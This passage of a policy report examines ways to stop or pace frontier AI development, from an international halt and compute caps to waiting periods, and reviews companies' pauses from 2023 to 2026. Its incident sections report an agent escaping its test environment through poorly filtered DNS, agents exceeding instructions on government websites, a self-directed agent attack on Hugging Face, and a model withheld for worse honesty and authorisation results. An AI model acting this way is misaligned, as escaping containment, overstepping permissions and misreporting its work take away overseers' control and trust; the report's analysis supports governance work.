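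Under this design, Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or block the training of new models. The project would set risk thresholds at which work must halt, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. The project would need a safety case to pass each formal checkpoint. Staff would have to report dangerous capabilities well before those capabilities reached the level that requires a pause. For urgent warnings, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel modelled on CRITIC, a US intelligence system. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

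This would be a more binding stop-condition than any company has adopted, because the people running the project could not overrule the board. The strongest objection is that the project would replace a race between companies with a more hostile one between countries. When all capabilities are public, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a 45 percent risk with five teams at enmity 0.5. Merging the five into two national teams at enmity 1 lowers the risk only to 42 percent.

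The motive for the merger might make this worse. In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government that had created a project to win that race would find it hard to let the board stop the project.

Hastings-Woodhouse responds that the leadership should keep the option of abandoning the race, prepare for negotiations with rivals, and develop technology to verify an agreement. Two governments might also reach an agreement more easily than a dozen companies. But a national project would then be most useful as a step towards an international agreement, because without such an agreement the board would face the same pressure from abroad that companies now face from each other.

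### An international halt

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), has drafted an agreement of this kind. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the US paused alone, and that developers elsewhere might catch up in a couple of years if the US and China both paused. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that would eventually include almost every country, and they think the halt might have to last for decades.

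The draft would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 operations, which is less than developers used for DeepSeek-R1, released in early 2025. Runs above 10^22 operations would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Members would first respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

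The strongest objection is that a country could cheat secretly. Scher and colleagues reply that advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a small number of suppliers, and that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance it. Governments could track the chips, interview the researchers and protect whistleblowers. This is plausible for a large project today but less so for a small one later, because the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years.

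Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable. The ban would keep the limit effective for longer, but research is harder to monitor than chips, and enforcement would give governments considerable power over scientists. They accept that this creates a risk of authoritarian abuse, but argue that letting a few people control a superintelligence would be riskier. They also considered decommissioning existing chips, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using existing AI, which makes the agreement more acceptable but also easier to break.

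Some of the necessary technology does not exist yet. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which concerns governments' promises about how they will use powerful AI, lists verifying claims about AI systems among the unsolved problems. Scher and colleagues also concede that there was no political will for their agreement in 2025, and suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

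Starting slowly is risky because the easier form of the agreement depends on stopping before anyone has trained a catastrophically dangerous model. *The Closing Window* (2026) explains that a halt before then can leave people free to run existing models, while a later halt would also require governments to monitor how people use them, even on small clusters of chips. Scher and colleagues say the same applies once AI can substantially automate AI research, and Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had crossed its own threshold for that capability.

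## Forecasting models: how much time a stop or delay would buy

A rule that holds back one model for 60 days may not delay dangerous capabilities by 60 days, because the developer keeps working in the meantime. Researchers estimate the effect with forecasting models, which simulate AI progress with and without the rule. Most estimates for the proposals of late 2026 come from one such model, built by the AI Futures Project, and depend heavily on how much AI speeds up its own development.

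Many people supported pacing by then, but they had not agreed on a mechanism. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complained that "no one knows what that means" and that many of the proposed mechanisms were flawed. Most of the debate has been about three designs: a safety-case gate, a waiting period and a cap on research computing.

### How the three designs work

A safety-case gate blocks a model until its developer has shown that the model is safe enough. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) describes a version in which a company must argue convincingly that the model will not cause harm or escape human control. If outside auditors find the argument unconvincing, the company halts development until it has dealt with their concerns. The auditors have to judge the model's abilities, tendencies and safeguards, all of which are hard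 to measure. A company could game the gate by seeking out a lenient auditor or avoiding the tests most likely to embarrass it.

A waiting period depends mainly on a date. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one in detail. The developer would send an auditor a hash (a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights) and, for a fixed number of days, could use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. The auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific emergency, such as a harmful model already causing damage.

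The auditor still has to know how capable the model is and what the staff use it for. A developer might try to avoid the wait by making many small upgrades, none of which counts as a new model. To counter this, the design compares each version with the last model that completed its wait, so small gains eventually add up to a covered model. It also lets the developer keep training a model during the wait, because a ban would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing. Better methods would also accumulate during the ban and could then cause a sudden jump in capability once it ended.

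Under a cap on research computing, developers can use their newest models immediately but can devote only a limited share of their computing power to building better ones. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs and classify it as capabilities research or other work. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second category. An outside auditor would check the figures. In their example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64 percent of its computing to 19 percent and uses most of the freed computing to serve customers.

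The most obvious way to cheat is to classify capabilities research as safety research, since a project can improve both. Dean and Larsen would count a project that does both as capabilities research. A company could also rent computing elsewhere and leave it out of the log, or train new models on the answers it generates for customers. Dean and Larsen think determined cheating would defeat their basic auditing method, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all the company's computing, a developer capped at 15 percent could still do two-fifths more research than the rule allowed.

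Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid the classification problem in an earlier proposal, *How to pace the US frontier*. They suggested that companies spend at least 70 percent of their computing on customers and 25 percent on safety research, and publish nearly all the code and results from the safety work. A company would have little reason to hide capabilities research in its safety work if rivals could read it.

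A waiting period needs similar records. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a developer could break almost any such rule by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. A waiting period may not be much easier to enforce than a cap, though it is easier to write down.

### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's 14-day trial

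*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposed a waiting period as one of five principles for US legislation. Amodei still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and presented the wait as a speed limit. According to the passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

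As worded, the wait would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer could immediately use a modestly upgraded model to work on its successor. The wait also would not stop a developer from selling the new model or using it for safety research.

Anthropic voluntarily adopted a shorter wait "as an experiment". For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at improving future models' capabilities, according to the commitment quoted by Häggström (2026) in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Anthropic can still use the model for other purposes, and it decides which research is "aimed at" improving capabilities. Häggström, who thinks development should stop altogether, called the offer inadequate.

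### What the AI Futures model estimates

The AI Futures Project's model simulates how AI gradually takes over building AI. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) describes three stages. AI first automates coding, which lets a company run experiments faster. It then acquires what the group calls research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. Finally, AI does all the research and improves itself. The main inputs are computing power, human labour, the speed-up from automated coding and how fast research taste improves. Some of these values come from data, and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

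The group originally used METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks AI can complete to estimate when AI would automate coding. By August 2026 it had added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew what task length would correspond to full automation, or whether any finite length would.

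Two later milestones matter for the delay estimates. The group calls the first a Superhuman AI Researcher, which fully automates AI research. At that point a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and could do nearly all white-collar work. The forecast date for the second milestone is less certain because the model converts research ability into general ability very roughly.

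Lifland reports the group's median estimates for both milestones. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
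| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |

These are medians from wide distributions. They assume that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. Amodei's version, which exempts smaller improvements, would probably gain less time. The two sets of figures agree, but this is weak confirmation because both come from the same model.

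The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If a developer's current model makes research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and its new model would make it three times as fast, then during a 60-day wait the developer does 120 days' worth of ordinary research instead of 180. Once the wait ends, it makes up the missing 60 days' worth in 20 days, so the wait delays its research by 20 days. These delays add up over successive models, so later milestones are delayed longer.

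Anthropic also postponed a pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by six weeks while continuing its research. The AI Futures model estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. If the estimate is roughly right, about 95 percent of the postponement gained no time, because a later run can use what the researchers learned in the meantime.

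A cap on research computing appears to gain more time. In a blog post on their proposal, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", the period of rapid self-improvement, by a year. They think even this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. In September, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two" before critical capabilities arrived. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time.

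### If AI speeds up research less than expected

The effect of a waiting period depends on how much better the new model is at research than the old one. If it is no better, the wait does not slow research and so buys no time. In the worked example, the new model gives a three-times speed-up, and a 60-day wait sets research back 20 days. That delay would be 30 days with a four-times speed-up and about 5 days with a 2.2-times speed-up.

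The best available measurement is imprecise. METR estimated in autumn 2026 that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, with a range of roughly 1.2 to 2.4. The estimate led all the update's contributors to forecast that AI would probably automate AI research fully in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed progress substantially.

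Some sceptics doubt that this speed-up will feed on itself, because they expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold research back, or new ideas to become harder to find. Others argue that AI can learn general problem-solving only through slow, expensive real-world experience, which a data centre cannot supply. The AI Futures model allows for the first two possibilities, and in some of its runs the intelligence explosion stalls until more computing power arrives. In December 2025 one of its developers put the chance of going from automated coding to superintelligence within a year at only 30 percent.

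*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) builds this scepticism into a rival model. The model assumes that better methods come from experiments and that the computing power available for experiments sets the pace of progress, which rules out runaway progress through software alone. It measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete. In the model, if computing power grows half as fast, task length also grows half as fast. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable.

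Taken literally, this model implies that a waiting period would gain nothing, because AI researchers do not speed up progress in the model. A cap would still slow progress because it cuts the computing available for experiments. If a company's total computing triples every year, reducing the research share from 64 to 15 percent sets its research computing back by about 16 months. That is broadly in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate of a year, although the two models differ on what drives progress. After the initial cut, research computing would grow as fast as before, so a regulator would have to keep lowering the cap to keep slowing progress.

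The AI Futures Project's forecast dates have moved by much more than the delays it estimates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that one forecaster's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first three months of 2026. The delay estimates can still be useful because an error in the starting date affects the runs with and without the rule alike, and much of it cancels out when they are compared. An error in how strongly AI speeds up research does not cancel out, and this input matters most for a waiting period.

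Recent experience counts somewhat against the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it, as had AI experts to a lesser extent. But those forecasts were about how fast AI would improve, not what would happen if a developer waited.

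### Capability gates or speed limits

Westover, writing for the AI Futures Project, argues that safety-case gates are the wrong way to slow AI for now. He compares them to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may work less well than expected. He also argues that a gate does nothing about methods that a rival could steal before the developer builds a dangerous model, and that a promise to stop later is less convincing to other companies and governments than slowing down now.

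His other main objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to make judgements without a principled basis while companies pressed them to let work continue. Westover expects that dangerous models would often pass, and would then have the auditors' approval. Auditors might also favour some companies over others.

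He also worries that a gate might hold development up for too long and let an adversary get ahead. This is in tension with the fear that auditors will approve too much, but either could happen, depending on who has the burden of proof. Because the science is immature, stopping work until the developer proves its model safe means a long halt, while letting work continue until an auditor proves danger means almost no halt.

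The case for gating is that it depends on how dangerous a model is. A waiting period applies equally to harmless and dangerous models, and on day 91 the developer may use either, whatever the tests found. In August, Lifland and colleagues had described a limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as their best guess at the ideal system. It would reward companies for choosing safer methods, even ones ten times less efficient, and let them proceed when they had a strong safety case. The group thought it needed more preparation than the alternatives, so Westover's objection is mostly about timing.

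In the meantime, Westover would accept a six-month waiting period, a tight limit on research computing or both. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) slightly preferred the cap, but thought the best policy would combine its immediate effect with the longer-term benefits of a waiting period. A long enough wait also postpones when an AI could sabotage safety research or shape its successor to its own ends, a benefit that estimates of lost days leave out.

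Besides delaying new capabilities, a company can help safety research catch up by giving it more computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that takes this computing power from its customers, which leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. In the paper's main example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, within one percentage point of the result from the best tested rule that also cut capabilities research. The result depends on an assumed rate at which safety research reduces risk. If safety researchers mostly need time rather than computing power, a cap or a delay would reduce risk more.

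Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks developers can make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Lifland replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. A wait that sets developers back two to five months might fit within that lead.

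## The record of companies under competition, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, several AI companies have approached the thresholds in their own rules, or had accidents those rules did not cover, while rivals were only months away. Their conduct is the most direct evidence on whether voluntary stop-conditions last. Most of this evidence comes from the companies' own announcements. Anthropic's case is the longest and best documented.

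### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its protections fell behind the AI Safety Level (ASL) its models had reached. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time. ASL-3 was for models that could substantially help people of modest means and expertise to make chemical or biological weapons. The company promised to define each higher level before its models reached the level below it.

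Anthropic has since said it hoped the policy would force its own staff to treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, and put pressure on other companies to adopt similar rules. It also hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments. In 2023 it already suspected that one company could not build the strictest safeguards alone, and it hoped governments would be helping by the time those safeguards were needed.

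The ASL-3 tripwire fired in May 2025, when Anthropic was preparing to release Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had crossed the weapons threshold. Anthropic activated the ASL-3 protections without having confirmed that the model had crossed it. The protections included tighter security for the model's weights, and classifiers, which are separate models that scan users' requests and the main model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic released Opus 4 the same day.

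This is the best example so far of a written tripwire working. The company acted on a warning it could have argued away, and by its own account it developed better classifiers to comply. But eight days before the activation, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. Such insiders are very hard to stop, so the change may have been a sensible correction, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a company weakening the rule to match the security it had built.

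The case is also weak evidence of whether a company would pause. The safeguards were ready when the model was, and Anthropic found their cost reasonable, so it never had to choose between keeping the rule and releasing the model.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed the promise to pause and gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Quick tests of biological knowledge could no longer settle whether a model was dangerous, and slower laboratory studies were out of date by the time they finished. Anthropic had added safeguards because of this uncertainty, but uncertain evidence was a poor basis for asking other companies and governments to act.

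Second, the US government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little progress at the federal level. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the safeguards required at higher levels. RAND had described its top security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this because it would defeat the purpose of the policy. It preferred to change the rule openly before its models reached those levels.

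Critics call this a broken promise, and they have a good case. A promise to pause when safeguards lag is only useful when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as that situation approached. People outside the company had reason to take the pause seriously, since Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had defended such policies in an October 2023 essay, *RSPs are pauses done right*. Critics also doubt the value of the reports and roadmaps that replaced the promise, because the company can tell the public about a danger and still keep training and releasing models.

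Defenders of the change, including Karnofsky, think the old rule was unworkable because less careful developers would take the lead if Anthropic stopped alone. Some also say that voluntary policies were always partly a trial of measures that regulators could later require, and that this purpose did not depend on any company's promise being unbreakable. Anthropic can point to some success here, because California, New York and the European Union have all since moved to make developers publish safety frameworks.

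"Unworkable" is ambiguous in this argument. Even if Anthropic could not build the safeguards, it could have followed the rule by pausing, as the 2023 text required. It had come to think that pausing while its competitors continued was unworkable. That may be right, but competition was not a new problem in 2026, since the original policy had warned about a race to the bottom. The main new fact was that governments had not stepped in.

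The promise had begun to weaken in October 2024, when Anthropic added a footnote saying that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer crossed a threshold without equivalent ones. The footnote was a competitor clause, and the later removal of the promise was a repeal, one of the four ways a stop-condition can fail. Anthropic at least repealed it publicly and gave its reasons, so outsiders could see that the rule was gone.

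### Late reports and looser rules elsewhere

A launch date can limit the time for the tests on which a tripwire depends. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted the safety tests for its GPT-4o model into about a week to meet a planned launch. OpenAI said it had followed its process. Even if it did, hurried tests are more likely to miss a dangerous ability, and nobody can invoke a stop over an ability the tests missed.

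OpenAI also failed to deliver resources it had promised for safety. In July 2023 it pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received that share. This was a funding pledge, not a stop-condition, but a company that can't spare computing power for safety research in ordinary times will probably find it even harder to pause.

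In April 2025 OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework, dropping persuasion from the risks it tracked and adding its competitor clause. The same month it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Whether that was fair depends on the definition of "frontier", which OpenAI decided for itself.

Google DeepMind relied on a similar distinction when it described the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental". Google made the model available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and risks, until about three weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made at Seoul. Users could already run the model during those weeks, so the label did not change any danger it posed. This is a case of reinterpretation, though it concerns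 a duty to report rather than a duty to stop.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, simply missed its deadline. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and promised a final one within three months. The final version appeared in late August, after the company had released Grok 4, its most capable model at the time, without a safety report.

Meta published its framework on time in February 2025. In May it postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, a very large model, in its best-known delay that year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta did so because the model had not improved enough on earlier ones. Companies often hold products back for reasons like this, so a postponed launch is not in itself evidence of caution.

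The most systematic study of whether companies keep such promises is by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, who in 2025 scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments made to the White House. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the average was only 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could score only what companies had disclosed, so a company with good but secret security would get the same zero as one with none. The study did not cover promises to stop, because the White House commitments contained none. The results suggest that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept its word, which makes the promise easier to break.

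### OpenAI's stops in 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its Astra model had Critical cyber capability, the level at which its own framework calls for a halt to further development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would instead slow development until the right safeguards were in place, and would pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI said it had also scaled up its testing of the safeguards.

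OpenAI had an argument for slowing instead of halting. The halt applies to a model that reaches the threshold, and the company had said only that Astra might have reached it. In 2025, Anthropic had treated the same kind of doubt as a reason to apply the next level's protections in full. OpenAI's reading gives developers more freedom when the evidence is unclear, as it usually was by 2026.

Despite the slowdown, Astra reached customers within 35 days of the warning. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by 11 September OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra, and that heavy use had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 tier. OpenAI may have built adequate safeguards by then or found that the model was less dangerous than it had feared. Outsiders cannot check either explanation because there is no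 published standard for Critical models.

OpenAI also paused training twice, first after the break-in at Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) described a pause in only some training. The pause was over or partial by 20 September, because an agent in another training run got out of its test environment that day.

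*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报, describes the escape. The agent was supposed to look up information. It tried and failed to reach a search engine directly, then exploited poor filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to contact a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company blocked the route in two separate layers of protection. It also permanently abandoned the training run and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model on its assigned task.

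On 25 September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its latest models, along with any internal use that let them operate tools, but kept its public products running. It announced the pause a few hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case, agents posted freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again in future.

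These pauses are real stops, and the monitoring worked much better in September than it had in July. But OpenAI chose to pause after something had gone wrong. No one outside the company set the restart condition, and there is no published measure of "confident".

Three days later OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model that had been due to reach customers in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model was more persistent at finishing tasks than before. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of staying within what the user had authorised and one of honestly reporting what it had done.

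Neither of those tests corresponds to a threshold in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI therefore withheld a model for a fault its thresholds do not cover, after releasing another that it had thought might meet one of them. This is some evidence that the company's staff care about more than complying with the written rules, but it also makes those rules a poor guide to what the company will do.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol at about the time it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Sol nearly matched the withheld model at coding and computer use for a fifth of the price, according to *你放假，AI在进化* (梁, 2026), a Chinese review of that week's AI news. By 17 November, at most seven weeks after withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI also had a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI compared that day with Anthropic's newest model.

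### The calls to slow down

The chief executives of both companies called throughout the autumn for the AI race to slow down. Amodei's position had begun to shift in June, when he wrote that transparency laws, export controls and data collection were not enough. He wanted mandatory testing of advanced models and for the government to have the power to block dangerous ones. Employees of frontier companies issued a public statement in July.

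In September Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down. He cited the acceleration in AI research and the attack on Hugging Face, in which a large group of agents pursued a goal nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group with greater abilities could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Similar but milder incidents had happened at other companies, including his own, and he thought every developer should act as if the attack had happened to it.

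He also said he had not supported the calls for a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive or to act on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. He compared studying those models to doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. This is a fair point about research on misbehaving models, but lawmakers, security engineers and people preparing defenses against biological attacks could have used the time without a more capable model to study.

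Siddiqui reported that Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting he was considering coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers, although agreement might be hard to reach. The meeting came after several resignations and warnings from former researchers.

The two companies kept competing. *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026) reported that they released cheaper versions of their flagship models within hours of each other on about 22 September. The releases did not strictly contradict the calls, which were about the most advanced capabilities. But revenue from cheap models helps pay for the next expensive ones, and neither company wanted to leave that revenue to the other.

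Competition law was also an obstacle to coordination, because it generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, and he asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers based their claim of an illegal agreement on the company leaders' public support for slowing down.

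Even if the suit fails, companies that fear similar claims may avoid discussing what would trigger a pause and how long it would last, the details a joint stop most needs. A developer that slows down on its own or to comply with a law does not have this problem. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but said guidance from regulators would help. Guidance might be enough for sharing test results, but it would give much weaker protection to an agreement to stop training.

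### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had decided that these models needed better alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay did not follow an accident or a suspected one, according to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

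Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported that Anthropic was at the same time pausing general releases until its misuse classifiers improved, and that the pause had already delayed some launches. Constantin adds that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. Dozens of technical staff had also moved from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others were following, including several of the most senior leads.

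The staff moves may matter more than the postponement, because moving senior researchers off capabilities work slows the research itself for as long as they stay away. The AI Futures Project estimates that the postponement delayed progress by only days.

No rule required any of this. Anthropic had met its automated-research threshold by then, but Amodei did not attribute the delay to the conditional promises in its policy. In February the company had dropped a promise to pause, and in November it slowed down voluntarily. Its defenders can say that it never needed the promise. Critics can answer that the company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and that it chose six weeks because it could bear a delay of that length.

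The rivals kept going. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Amodei hopes for what he calls a race to the top, in which other companies copy good practices to attract staff and customers. He says he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and that those companies then become much more interested in it. That mechanism is plausible for publishing research or admitting evaluators, but less so for delays, because a rival gives up progress by copying a delay and gains ground by ignoring it.

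### Commercial motives

Both companies' restraint coincided with large financial plans. In June Anthropic published a report on self-improving AI that urged leading laboratories to slow or temporarily pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing at a valuation near $1 trillion only days earlier. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei's proposals that month would revive accusations that Anthropic wants strict rules to lock in its own dominance and that it uses frightening scenarios as marketing.

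The first accusation has some logic. A company near the front gains if everyone slows down together, because nobody can overtake it. It gains much less from slowing down alone, so the accusation explains the calls for legislation better than it explains the November delay.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later it announced the delay, and its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The rise does not show that investors reward caution, because The Next Web and the Associated Press both published their reports after trading had closed, and other news could have moved the price. But it does make it hard to argue that the announcement immediately hurt Anthropic financially.

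Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview is a fair example, since Anthropic kept a valuable product from most customers for nine weeks. But outsiders mostly do not know what the company gave up, so they cannot easily weigh the claim.

OpenAI had its own commercial reasons to hold back. 梁 reported that some investment bank analysts thought withholding GPT-6.1 Astra was shrewd, because a company with large corporate and government customers could face claims, penalties and a lasting loss of trust if an agent caused a data breach. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September, so a training pause would cost it less if the idle chips could serve paying customers. Altman said it would be a bad time to list shares while public worry about AI was growing, and the company's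 finance chief told staff to expect a listing in 2027. Meanwhile, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in other funding at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, so its pauses had evidently not scared investors off.

A stop made for commercial reasons is still useful, because an unreleased model does no harm to customers, whatever the company's motive. But the motive helps predict when companies will stop again. If they stop when stopping protects their reputation or when they have little to lose, they will probably continue to in similar conditions, but the record gives less reason to expect them to stop when it would lose them the lead.

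### How long the stops lasted

The main cases of 2026 were all short, or open-ended when the company announced them.

| What the company held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|
| General release of Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber abilities outside the thresholds in Anthropic's policy | About 9 weeks, until a version with safeguards |
| Release of GPT-6 Astra | Possible Critical cyber capability | At most 5 weeks after the warning |
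| OpenAI's frontier training, first pause | The break-in at Hugging Face | Some training under way by 20 September |
| OpenAI's frontier training, second pause | Agents exceeding their limits | Open-ended when announced |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse results on two behaviour tests | Stronger successor within 7 weeks |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next models | The company's own judgement | At least 6 weeks, to January |

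OpenAI's nine-month delay of the full GPT-2 in 2019 is probably still the longest that a leading developer has held back a release, and OpenAI kept developing new models throughout. No leading developer is known to have stopped training its best models for more than several weeks while its rivals continued.

These few cases show that companies are sometimes willing to add burdensome safeguards on uncertain evidence, withhold finished models and interrupt training without a legal order. They don't show how often companies ignore a warning, because a company that ignores one has no reason to announce it. METR thinks Anthropic may have crossed its research threshold months before saying so, which suggests that such cases could exist. It is also unknown what the companies would have done if they had faced a weaker rival, a longer stop or less public attention after the summer's accidents.

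The two most cautious companies also slowed down at around the same time, which made slowing down easier for each. Anthropic will face a harder test in January. If its security and alignment work is not finished by then, it will have to either extend the delay while OpenAI and Google DeepMind are free to train, or start pretraining below the standard it set for itself.

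## Governments and outside evaluators: who has been able to stop a model

Nobody outside Anthropic has clear legal power to make it extend its training delay in January. Outsiders gained a good deal of access to the leading AI companies in 2026, and some won the right to publish what they found. But the US government is the only outside party known to have made a leading developer withdraw a finished model, which it did in June.

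The table ranks outsiders, roughly from weakest to strongest, by the most they can do: see information that the public cannot, publish it, delay a model, or forbid one.

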